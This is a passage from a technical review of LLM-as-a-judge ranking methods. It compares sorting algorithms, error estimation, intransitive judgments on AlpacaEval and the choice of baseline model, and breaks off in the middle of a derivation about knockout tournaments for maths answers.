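Instead of sorting, one could use the same number of calls to compare random pairs and calculate a ranking from the results. Liu and colleagues tried this on SummEval, drawing between 1 and 240 comparisons for each set of 16 summaries (240 covers every pair in both orders) and ranking the summaries by win rate or Elo rating. Merge sort typically needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo to reach a similar correlation with human ratings.

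This is good evidence for sorting short lists, but Elo is a weak baseline. It updates the ratings after every comparison, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over time, but texts don't change. A Bradley-Terry model fits all the comparisons at once and might narrow the gap. The test also doesn't show what happens on long lists, where a sorting mistake can move a text further.

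PairS with both presentation orders did slightly better than win rates and Elo ratings calculated from all 240 calls. Liu and colleagues credit the sort with choosing the most informative pairs, but that can't be the full explanation, because the 240 calls already include every pair the sort could choose. The difference may come from how the methods combine answers. When the answers from the two orders conflict, a win count gives each text one win, while PairS, like TrustJudge, combines the probabilities from both orders and can still find a winner.

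### Ranking documents for search

In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) had already used sorting to rank search results. For each query, they took the 100 passages ranked highest by BM25, a standard formula based on matching words, and had an LLM rerank them. Each prompt contained the query and two passages, and the model chose the more relevant passage. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted conflicting answers as a tie.

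They tested three ways to build a ranking:

- **All pairs.** Each passage gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie. This takes 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 calls.
- **Heapsort.** This algorithm arranges the passages in a tree with the best at the top, removes it, repairs the tree and repeats. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to n log(n).
- **Sliding passes.** The model starts at the bottom of the BM25 ranking and compares neighbours, swapping them if the lower one is better. One pass takes 99 comparisons and can carry the best passage all the way to the top. Ten passes are enough to find the top ten if the judge makes no mistakes.

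The quality measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards rankings that put relevant passages in the top ten, with more credit for higher places. These are the results with FLAN-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters:

| Method | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Average of seven BEIR collections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 alone | 50.6 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| All pairs | 72.4 | 70.7 | 52.8 |
| Heapsort | 71.9 | 69.4 | 49.8 |
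| Ten sliding passes | 72.7 | 70.5 | 53.6 |

Heapsort lost about one point on the two TREC test sets and three on average across the BEIR collections. The loss was larger on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, where quality fell from 75.7 with all pairs to 67.1 with heapsort. BM25 alone scored 67.9, so using the model with heapsort made the ranking on this collection slightly worse.

Sliding passes averaged higher than all pairs on the BEIR collections with about a fifth of the calls, but most of that advantage comes from Touché, a collection of debate arguments. BM25 scored 44.2 there, sliding passes 37.9 and all pairs 29.7. The model's preferences apparently differed from the human relevance ratings, and ten passes preserved more of the original ranking than the other methods did. Without Touché, all pairs averaged 56.6, sliding passes 56.2 and heapsort 53.8. A shortcut can therefore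 score higher than a full round robin when the judge is poor, because the judge's preferences affect its ranking less.

The passes also depend on a good starting order. When Qin and colleagues reversed the BM25 ranking for TREC 2019, the score from comparing all pairs hardly changed, but the score from ten sliding passes dropped from 72.7 to 64.8. They describe this drop as "quite robust", although heapsort's score fell much less on the same test set. A developer ranking 100 chatbot answers would usually have no BM25 ranking to start from.

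### Counting calls instead of comparisons

Sorting theory usually measures an algorithm's efficiency by the number of comparisons it makes. In *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025) instead count calls to the model, with a batch of comparisons counting as one call. This changes which algorithm is most efficient.

Quicksort benefits most from batching. It picks one text, called the pivot, and compares every other text with it. These comparisons don't depend on each other, so they can run together. The results split the other texts into a better group and a worse group, and the process repeats within each. In heapsort, each comparison depends on the result of the one before, so they have to run one at a time.

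The sliding passes are based on bubblesort, which often compares the same pair again on a later pass. Caching, or storing answers for reuse, avoids these repeated calls to the model. It cut bubblesort's calls by an average of 46%, but bubblesort still needed more calls than heapsort.

Wisznia and colleagues tested the algorithms on finding the top ten of 100 search results. With Flan-T5-Large on TREC 2019, the numbers were:

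| Algorithm | Comparisons | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heapsort | 231 | 231 |
| Quicksort, batches of 2 | 276 | 125 |
| Quicksort, batches of up to 128 | 276 | 13 |
| Bubblesort, with caching | 844 | 388 |

Making fewer calls doesn't always save time. Wisznia and colleagues also timed heapsort and one version of quicksort on six collections with an Nvidia A100 chip. In total, quicksort in batches of two took about 10% longer than heapsort, although it made 43% fewer calls. With batches of up to 128, quicksort made about one-sixteenth as many calls and was about 5.5 times faster. Large batches clearly help, but counting a batch of 128 as one call overstates the time saved, because the batch takes longer than a single comparison.

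Batching and caching don't change the ranking an algorithm produces, but switching algorithms can. Wisznia and colleagues describe ranking quality as relatively stable across algorithms. On SciFact with Flan-T5-Large, however, bubblesort scored 69.2, heapsort 67.5, and the four versions of quicksort between 57.9 and 63.7. The initial BM25 ranking scored 67.9, so a developer who chose quicksort for its speed would have made the ranking worse.

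### Sorting networks and 100 texts

A sorting network fixes all its comparisons in advance. For four texts, the first round compares positions 1 and 2 and, at the same time, positions 3 and 4, moving the better text of each pair to the lower-numbered position. The second round does the same with positions 1 and 3 and positions 2 and 4, which puts the best text in position 1 and the worst in position 4. A final comparison between positions 2 and 3 completes the ranking. This takes five comparisons but only three rounds.

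*Verbalized Algorithms* (Lall, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) used LLM comparisons to run a bitonic sorting network, a standard design for long lists. It also tested KwickSort, which works like quicksort with parallel comparisons. Even if the judge's preferences contain cycles, KwickSort's ranking contradicts, on average, at most three times as many preferences as the ranking that contradicts the fewest. If that minimum is 50 of the 4,950 preferences, KwickSort will contradict at most 150 on average. This guarantee covers only agreement with the judge, whose preferences may be wrong.

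The algorithms would rank 100 texts from best to worst in very different ways. The table assumes that any number of calls can run at once. A round ends when the algorithm has to wait for answers before choosing the next comparisons.

| Method | Comparisons | Calls with both orders | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round robin | 4,950 | 9,900 | 1 |
| Bitonic network | 1,008 to 1,400 | 2,016 to 2,800 | 28 |
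| Heapsort | about 1,000 | about 2,000 | about 1,000 |
| Quicksort | about 650 | about 1,300 | about 12 |
| Merge sort | up to 573 | up to 1,146 | up to 194 |

The network figure comes from a design with 128 positions and 28 rounds of 64 comparisons. With 100 texts, 28 positions are empty, and comparisons with an empty position need no call. The quicksort figures are averages for random pivots. Merge sort can merge several pairs of lists at once, but merging the last two lists of 50 can take 99 comparisons in a row.

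If every round took one second, quicksort would finish in about 12 seconds, merge sort in just over three minutes and heapsort in about 17 minutes. The round robin would be fastest, but it needs almost eight times as many calls as quicksort. On hardware that handles 128 calls at a time, the round robin would take 78 batches and quicksort about 24 at most, because each quicksort round compares a text with no more than one pivot.

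Lall and colleagues tested their methods on lists of up to 100 texts with known values, ranking Amazon and Yelp reviews by star rating, sentences by sentiment and cities by population. KwickSort offered the best balance of speed and accuracy, ahead of the bitonic network. With the 4-billion-parameter version of the Qwen3 model, it ranked reviews and cities more accurately than the 32-billion-parameter version did by scoring each text separately, and did about as well on sentiment. Averaging over both presentation orders improved accuracy considerably and sometimes reduced the running time, because less biased answers split the list more evenly.

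Scoring the cities had the same problem as in Landesberg's experiment. The model scored each city from 1 to 5 without seeing the others, so the scores were too coarse to rank a list of only small towns.

Lall and colleagues could also reduce the running time by storing the model's intermediate calculations. Every comparison prompt starts with the same instructions, and many continue with the same first text, so the software doesn't have to process the shared beginning again. Unlike the caching in bubblesort, this speeds up comparisons the model has never made.

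### Estimating a judge's errors without an answer key

None of these algorithms measures how often the judge is wrong. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, proposes estimating this by having the judge compare every pair of texts in both orders, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

For each pair, the method gives a text 1 point if it wins in both orders, -1 if it loses in both and 0 if the answers conflict. A text's Copeland score is the sum of its points. If a judge makes no mistakes on five texts, the scores are 4, 2, 0, -2 and -4. Errors make the scores closer together. Li assumes that every answer is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others, so the two answers about a pair conflict with probability 2e(1 - e).

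Li then simulates judges with different error rates and finds the rate at which the simulated scores deviate from the perfect sequence about as much as the real judge's scores. Repeating this for subsets of different sizes makes the estimate more stable. In a variant with repeated comparisons, the error rate can depend on whether the better text comes first or second.

Li tested six LLMs on five sets of 100 texts. ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) had an estimated error rate of 13% when judging short poems. Across the models, estimates were mostly below 20% for slogans, poems and scientific abstracts, but ranged from 20% to 50% for meaningless paragraphs. This difference is a reasonable sanity check, since meaningless paragraphs give a judge little basis for a consistent ranking.

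But the poem results don't fit a uniform error rate. If ChatGPT were wrong 13% of the time on every pair, its answers would conflict on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of pairs. They actually conflicted on 39%. Separate error rates for the two orders, which Li estimates at 15.5% and 10%, still predict only 22%. A uniform 13% error rate would also give the best poem an expected score of about 73 out of 99, but the top poem scored 98. ChatGPT probably gave consistent answers about the poems it ranked highest and lowest, and conflicting ones about poems in the middle.

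The estimate also depends on the prompt. Li tried three variations, such as leaving out the type of text or writing the prompt in Chinese, and each changed the estimated error rates by 35% to 39% on average.

Li also concludes that rankings built from LLM comparisons are "NOT scalable", based on the chance that a text gets exactly the score it should. The best of N texts has to win every comparison in both orders, so its chance is (1 - e)^(2(N - 1)), where e is the error rate per comparison. With an error rate of 1%, this is 83% for ten texts and 14% for 100. With an error rate of 13%, it is 8% for ten texts and about one in a trillion for 100.

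The formula is correct under Li's assumptions, but an exact score is a much stricter requirement than a useful ranking. With a 13% error rate and 100 texts, random errors would typically shift a text's score by about 4.7 points. Neighbors in the true order would average about 1.5 points apart, so a typical text would end up about three places from where it belongs, or 3% of the list. With ten texts, the typical shift would be about one place, or 10% of the list. Measured as a share of the list, a round robin's accuracy improves as the list grows, because each text takes part in more comparisons and the errors partly cancel out.

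Sorting algorithms don't benefit in the same way. If error rates are equal, as Li assumes, an early mistake can send a text to the wrong half of even a long list, as in the AVL tree. Li's warning therefore applies more to the shortcuts than to the round robin it is based on.

The method measures how far a judge's choices depart from a consistent ranking, so a judge that always picks the longer text would get an estimated error rate of zero. Judges with low estimates can also disagree with each other, as Li's results for advertising slogans show. The estimated error rate was below 20% for five of the six models, but when Li ranked the slogans using Bradley-Terry fits, the highest Spearman's rho between any two models' rankings was only 0.34.

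## Cycles in AlpacaEval judgments

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counts violations of transitivity directly, whereas Liu and colleagues assessed transitivity by how much a ranking varied between runs. The paper uses AlpacaEval, a benchmark that tests chat models on 805 prompts, such as requests for information and coding problems. An LLM judge compares each model's response with that of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo, and the leaderboard ranks the models by how often they win.

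Comparing every model with a fixed baseline requires even fewer comparisons than a search tree. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, but the judge compares only the 19 that include the baseline. If X beats the baseline more often than Y does, X ranks above Y, even though the judge never compared the two.

### Twenty models and two judges

Xu and colleagues chose 20 models that also appear on Chatbot Arena, to compare their rankings with human votes. The models ranged from the small Vicuna 13B to GPT-4o. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo, which also judged its own responses, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates below may not hold for current judges.

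The judge saw a prompt with two responses, labelled "m" and "M", and had to answer with the label of the better one. The researchers recorded the probabilities the judge gave to the two labels. They ran each comparison twice in each presentation order and averaged the four results.

They then checked, prompt by prompt, whether the three preferences within sets of three models were transitive. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Each pair has three possible results, so there are 27 combinations, and 14 of them break transitivity under their definition. Two of these are cycles in which every comparison has a winner. The other 12 involve ties, and an accurate judge who misses small differences can produce some of them, as with the responses of quality 70, 73 and 76.

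Xu and colleagues also repeated the count without the tie band:

| Models, from best to worst on AlpacaEval | Gaps between them | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | large, large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | large, small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
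| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | small, large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | small, small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, violations were most common when all three models were close. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all possible sets of three from the 20 models. Without the tie band, at most 2.9% of the sets were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

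GPT-3.5-Turbo had far more violations with the tie band, but without it the two judges had similar rates. This is surprising because GPT-3.5-Turbo was a much worse judge. For more than 96% of prompts, its preference on at least one of the three pairs changed with the presentation order.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge has a slight but consistent preference for A over B and B over C, and a much stronger habit of picking the response it sees first:

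| Pair | Picks the preferred response when it comes first | Picks it when it comes second | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| B and C | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| A and C | 98% | 12% | 55% |

The averages rank A above B and B above C, without a cycle. With the tie band, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, which counts as a violation. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages were close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, determined the preferences that remained after position bias cancelled out, which would make the judge transitive without making it more accurate.

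### A measure of degree

Counting violations treats a narrow reversal the same as a total one, so Xu and colleagues added a second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation. For each of the three pairs, they use the Bradley-Terry model to predict the judge's preference from its preferences on the other two. They measure the gap between the predicted and actual preferences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and average it over the three pairs. The deviation was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.26 to 0.27 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

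This score measures departures from the Bradley-Terry model, which are not always failures of transitivity. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 99% of the time. These choices are about as transitive as they could be. But since A beats B and C equally often, the model predicts that B and C will each win half their comparisons with each other. This judge would score about 0.13 using natural logarithms, similar to GPT-4-Turbo. A judge can therefore get a high score just by being very confident.

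### How much position bias explains

To separate the causes, Xu and colleagues divided the prompts into two groups. In the consistent group, the judge had the same preference in both presentation orders for all three pairs. In the other group, at least one preference changed. These are GPT-4-Turbo's results for the three closest models:

| | Consistent prompts | Other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
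| Number of prompts | 217 | 588 |
| Violations with the tie band | 1 (0.5%) | 67 (11.4%) |
| Violations without the tie band | 1 (0.5%) | 22 (3.7%) |

Even the stronger judge gave a different verdict on at least one pair when the order was swapped for 73% of prompts, and almost all the violations came from those prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but is not the only cause, because some violations remain when the order makes no difference. They attribute these to the judge's reasoning, since the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. For these three models, however, only one prompt had such a violation.

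The table also can't show that position bias caused the other 67 violations. The order of two responses is most likely to change the judge's preference when they are nearly equal, which is also when a judge without position bias would produce the most cycles. Order-dependent preferences and cycles could therefore both come from the same difficult prompts.

A more direct test compares averaging the judge's preferences over both response orders with showing the responses in a random order. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging produced 17% to 44% fewer violations. The reduction was smallest for the three closest models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased violations because it turned many one-sided preferences into ties.

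### Changing the judge's instructions

Xu and colleagues also tried six versions of the judge's instructions on the three closest models. In some versions, the judge had to write a short explanation before choosing. Others included a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for the prompt, or let the judge declare a tie.

| Instructions | Consistent prompts | Violations with the tie band | Violations without it |
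| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Choice with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Explanation first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Explanation and checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Explanation, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Explanation and checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist removed four of the 68 violations, which could easily be chance. Without the tie band, it removed none. Asking for an explanation made the judge less sensitive to order but more than doubled the violations. So a method that reduces position bias doesn't necessarily reduce cycles.

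Part of this increase may come from how the researchers combined the answers. A model that has just argued for one response will usually choose it with near certainty. If the two orders lead to opposite choices, the average is close to 50%, and small differences between calls can decide the result. The comparison also covers only consistency. A judge that gives an explanation might agree with people more often despite producing more cycles, but Xu and colleagues don't report agreement with people for the different instructions.

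### From single prompts to whole models

The violations so far each occur within a single prompt. A leaderboard compares models by their win rates over all prompts, and cycles can occur there too.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's four calls per comparison, they found no such cycle in any of the 1,140 possible sets of three among the 20 models. When they used one randomly chosen call instead, they found a cycle: Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

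Cycles within prompts tend to disappear in the averages because they are rare and because cycles in opposite directions cancel out. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, also assume that hundreds of comparisons average out most of the damage from individual cycles.

But averaging can also create a cycle that no single prompt contains. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding, maths and writing prompts, and the judge ranks three models as follows:

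| Prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Maths | B | C | A |
| Writing | C | A | B |

The judge is transitive on every prompt, but the overall results still form a cycle. A beats B on coding and writing, B beats C on coding and maths, and C beats A on maths and writing, so each model wins two-thirds of the prompts against one rival and loses two-thirds against the other. Removing position bias wouldn't eliminate the cycle, because the cycle comes from real differences in what the models are good at.

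### One cycle, three rankings

A cycle between models makes a leaderboard depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose A beats B on 60% of prompts, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%. If a model's win rate against itself is 50%, the three possible baselines give three different rankings:

| Baseline | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
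| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Every model comes first under one baseline and last under another. Nothing about the responses or the judge has changed.

Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and an average of 61% kept their position between any two rankings. The order on such a leaderboard therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of baseline, although counting unchanged positions is a strict test, since one swap between neighbours moves two models.

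There were no cycles among these models, so cycles can't explain the changes. A ranking can depend on the baseline without them. Suppose X beats Y on 52% of prompts, and the two have these win rates against two weaker models:

| Baseline | Win rate of X | Win rate of Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 70% | 65% |
| Q | 55% | 60% |

X ranks above Y with P as the baseline and below Y with Q. There is no cycle, because X beats all the others and Y beats both P and Q. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore holds, but strong stochastic transitivity fails, because it requires X, which beats Y, to beat Q at least 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues give a milder real example. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model would predict that GPT-4-Turbo wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

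A leaderboard with a fixed baseline needs both the winners and the sizes of their wins to be consistent. A search tree needs only consistent winners, so it can work where a fixed baseline fails.

### A round robin as the remedy

Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other instead of with the baseline. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results, so each model's rating depends on all 19 opponents. Fitting to the judge's average probabilities instead of whole wins and losses brought the ranking slightly closer to the human one.

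They tested the result against Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2024, adjusted for response length and style. They also tried both methods with length control, a statistical correction for the judge's preference for longer responses.

| Method | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in the opposite order, out of 190 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed baseline | 0.814 | 0.632 | 35 |
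| Round robin | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, length control | 0.950 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round robin, length control | 0.964 | 0.863 | 13 |

The last column follows from Kendall's tau. The round-robin ranking agreed with people on four or five more pairs of models than the fixed-baseline ranking did, while length control gained 17 or 18 pairs. Correcting the judge's length bias therefore improved the ranking much more than removing its dependence on the baseline did. The gain of four or five pairs could also be partly luck, because it comes from a single set of 20 models.

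Yi 34B's rankings show why more comparisons did not help much. People ranked it 17th of 20 models, while the fixed-baseline method ranked it 7th and the round robin ranked it 8th. With length control, both methods ranked it 14th. A judge that overrates a model's long responses will do so against every opponent, so adding opponents does not correct the mistake.

The round robin also requires about 612,000 calls, four for each of its roughly 153,000 (190 × 805) comparisons.

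### Swim

Swim, short for Swiss-wise iterative matchmaking, is a cheaper method that Xu and colleagues based on binary search and on Swiss-system tournaments, where players face opponents with similar records. It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. The new model plays a randomly chosen model that is already in the ranking. They compete on all the prompts.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the results so far gives the new model a provisional strength.
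3. The new model next plays whichever unused opponent has the closest strength, and a new fit updates the strengths.
4. Step 3 repeats until the new model has faced about log2(s) opponents, where s is the number of models already in the ranking.

When Swim adds the 20th model, it compares that model with five others instead of all 19. In total, Swim needs 65 matches to rank 20 models, while a round robin needs 190 and a fixed baseline needs 19.

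Swim needs about as many matches as a balanced search tree needs comparisons, but later results can make up for a misleading loss, as they can in adaptive comparative judgement. Each match also covers 805 prompts, so luck affects it far less than it affects a single comparison between two texts.

Xu and colleagues drew random subsets of the models, running 2,000 trials for each subset size. Swim agreed with the human ranking almost exactly as well as the round robin did, and both did better than the fixed baseline at every size. But they ran this test without length control. On the full set, the fixed baseline with length control had a rho of 0.950, compared with 0.854 for the round robin without it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how Swim would compare with length-controlled AlpacaEval.

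### Which baselines work badly

Many developers will keep using a fixed baseline because it requires fewer comparisons, so it helps to know which model makes a good one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the choice of baseline with 22 models and 750 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult questions and creative writing tasks. Five openly available LLMs judged all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The judges could rate either response as slightly or clearly better, or rate the two as tied.

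The researchers built one ranking from each possible baseline and compared it with the full round robin and with human votes on Chatbot Arena. These are some of the results for the judge DeepSeek-V3, as Kendall's tau:

| Ranking | Agreement with round robin | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline Gemma 3 27B, a middling model | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Average over all 22 baselines | 0.901 | 0.480 |
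| Baseline Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| Baseline o3, the strongest model | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Full round robin | | 0.495 |

The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. A summary table in the same paper shows the same pattern with somewhat different figures for this judge, such as 0.371 instead of 0.324 for the lowest agreement with people. Across the five judges, agreement with people was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best baseline than with the worst. In a full round robin, the best judge's agreement was 0.18 higher than the worst judge's, so the choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

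Strong baselines are poor at separating other models because they win too often. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all 21 other models, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. If two weak models beat o3 on 15 and 22 prompts, the difference of seven is about what chance would produce. A very weak baseline has the opposite problem, since almost every model beats it.

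Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the baseline. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the best baseline by this measure. If a transitive judge could only return "win" or "loss", no baseline could make much more than 50% of prompts informative, because two models would get different verdicts only when the baseline's response ranked between theirs. Even with a baseline in the exact middle, about half of all pairs would be on the same side of it.

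This limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. If one model gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts, a standard statistical test would need 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and about 1,370 with o3, but Arena-Hard has only 750.

Developers can find a suitable baseline without a full evaluation. In the experiment, comparisons on ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a model from the middle of the group. For three models or fewer, they recommend comparing every pair, which requires no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside baseline.

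These findings suggest another explanation for Xu and colleagues' results. GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline, ranked third of the 20 models, so it was probably a poor choice for the same reason as o3. Some of the round robin's advantage may have come from giving weaker models opponents nearer their own level, rather than from handling intransitive preferences.

The round robin was also no closer to human opinion than a typical baseline in the newer study. Its tau of 0.495 means the judge and the human voters ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Having the judge make more comparisons does not remove this disagreement.

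### Do fewer cycles mean a better ranking?

Pokharel and colleagues simulated comparisons using a Bradley-Terry model with a known true order. The higher the coefficient of consistency, the closer the resulting ranking was to the true order. But the only source of error in these simulations was random noise, which produces both cycles and wrong answers. The simulations did not include systematic bias, such as a judge always preferring longer texts.

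They also tested three small LLMs on decisions about who should get help first. The models compared households seeking homeless services in St. Louis by vulnerability, and emergency patients at a Boston hospital by urgency. Each model judged 40% of the pairs in each of two runs. Pokharel and colleagues calculated the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles, and Kendall's tau between the rankings from the two runs:

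| People ranked | Llama 3 8B, consistency | Llama 3 8B, tau between runs | Qwen2.5 7B, consistency | Qwen2.5 7B, tau between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 561 homeless young people | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| 698 homeless families | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.793 | 0.930 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama had fewer cycles on all three lists, but Qwen's rankings were slightly more stable. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that developers should check both properties, because choosing a model by either one alone can be misleading. However, the evidence that the models differ in stability is thin, since tau differs by only 0.002 on two of the lists and only the list of families shows a clear gap. It is safer to conclude that Llama's lower rate of cycles didn't make its rankings more stable.

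Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triplets stayed constant as they lengthened the list of people being ranked. They contrast this with their idealised model, in which the share falls towards zero on longer lists. But they made the shorter lists by drawing people at random from the full list. A random triplet from a random subset is also a random triplet from the full list, so the average share had to stay the same. The result therefore can't show whether the judges behave as the idealised model predicts.

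The reported results measure only consistency within and between runs, not accuracy, although triage nurses had assigned every emergency patient an urgency level from 1 to 5 that could serve as a standard. Some of the cycles may not come from the judges' preferences. The models sometimes chose one person and then argued for the other, so the researchers used a second LLM to extract the final decision.

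### Training a judge on fewer contradictions

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to remove cycles through training. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare 14 models' responses to AlpacaEval prompts, then used its judgments to train the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as a judge.

Before training, they filtered the judgments, keeping about 80% of them. For each prompt, they looked for groups of responses linked by cycles, where following preferences or ties leads from any response in the group to any other. They ordered the responses within each group by number of wins and discarded the judgments that contradicted this order.

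They tested the trained judges on responses from seven other models:

| Judge | Responses in cyclic groups | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Max, the teacher | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on all judgments | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on filtered judgments | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Filtering made the small judge much more consistent. In a similar comparison, removing a random 20% of the judgments had almost no effect, so it mattered which judgments were discarded. But filtering raised the small judge's agreement with people by only 0.6 points. This gain may be due to chance, because the test used about 650 questions, which gives a single judge's agreement rate a standard error of nearly two points. The teacher had the most cycles of the three but still agreed with people most often.

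The filter can remove only judgments that conflict with others, so the small model still learns any consistent bias the teacher has, such as a preference for longer responses.

These percentages look much worse than Xu and colleagues' figures partly because they count responses rather than triplets. Seven responses form 35 triplets, so a single cyclic triplet is 2.9% of the triplets but contains 43% of the responses. Yu and colleagues also treat conflicting answers in the two presentation orders as ties, and these ties can link responses into a group.

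TrustJudge, which combines the judge's probabilities from both orders, also reduced violations of transitivity. Wang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the judge. They counted a judgment as correct only if it exactly matched a result that people had checked. A tie therefore counts as wrong when one response is better, so a method can raise its score just by producing fewer ties.

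Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 pairs right, gets 10 wrong, and calls the other 20 ties, for an exact match of 70%. Tossing a coin for each tie would raise this to about 80% without adding any information about the responses. A gain of up to 6.9 points therefore doesn't by itself show that TrustJudge judges better. A fairer test would give each tie half a point, as Landesberg did when comparing scores with direct comparisons.

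### Which cycles harm a comparison tree

Xu and colleagues found cycles within individual prompts, but none when they compared models by win rate over hundreds of prompts. A search tree that ranks whole models would use such win rates, so the cycles within prompts should have little effect on it. Any search tree would have put their 20 models in the same order, whichever model came first.

A tree that ranks several responses to one prompt has no such protection. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The first response inserted becomes the root, and the other two go to opposite sides of it, so the judge never compares them with each other. The root therefore serves as a fixed baseline. From best to worst, the ranking is C, A, B if A is the root; A, B, C if B is the root; and B, C, A if C is the root.

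No ranking can satisfy all three preferences, even after a round robin, but each response's results against the rest of the list can help separate the three.

The rates that Xu and colleagues measured probably also understate the problem for a typical tree. They averaged four calls for each comparison, while a developer trying to save money might make only one. Showing GPT-4-Turbo the responses in a random order, instead of averaging both orders, led to between 20% and 80% more violations. Developers also often rank many responses from the same model. These tend to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo was least transitive when responses were close.

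## Knockout tournaments between answers to maths problems

A developer who needs only one good answer can use a knockout tournament, which takes even fewer comparisons than a search tree. The judge compares candidate answers to the same problem in random pairs. Winners advance and losers drop out until one answer remains. Every match removes one candidate, so n candidates take n - 1 matches. For 100 answers that is 99, compared with about 600 for an AVL tree and 4,950 for a round robin.

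The tournament finds a winner but not a full ranking. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the losing finalist may not be the second-best answer, because the best answer may have knocked out the second-best in an earlier round. With eight candidates, this happens three times out of seven.

### How the share of correct answers grows

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, work out how often the winner is correct when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose a share p of the candidates is correct, and the judge picks a correct answer over a wrong one with probability c. A match can then go three ways:

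- Both answers are correct, with probability p². The winner is correct.
- One is correct, with probability 2p(1 - p). The winner is correct with probability c.
- Both are wrong, with probability (1 - p)². The winner is wrong.

The share of correct answers in the next round is therefore p² + 2cp(1 - p). Since p² equals p - p(1 - p), this simplifies to

next share = p + (2c - 1) × p(1 - p).

If c varies between pairs, the lowest value gives a minimum for the next share. The share grows whenever c is above one half and some answers are still wrong. For p = 0.3 and c = 0.7, the first round adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.084, which gives 0.38. Repeating the calculation gives:

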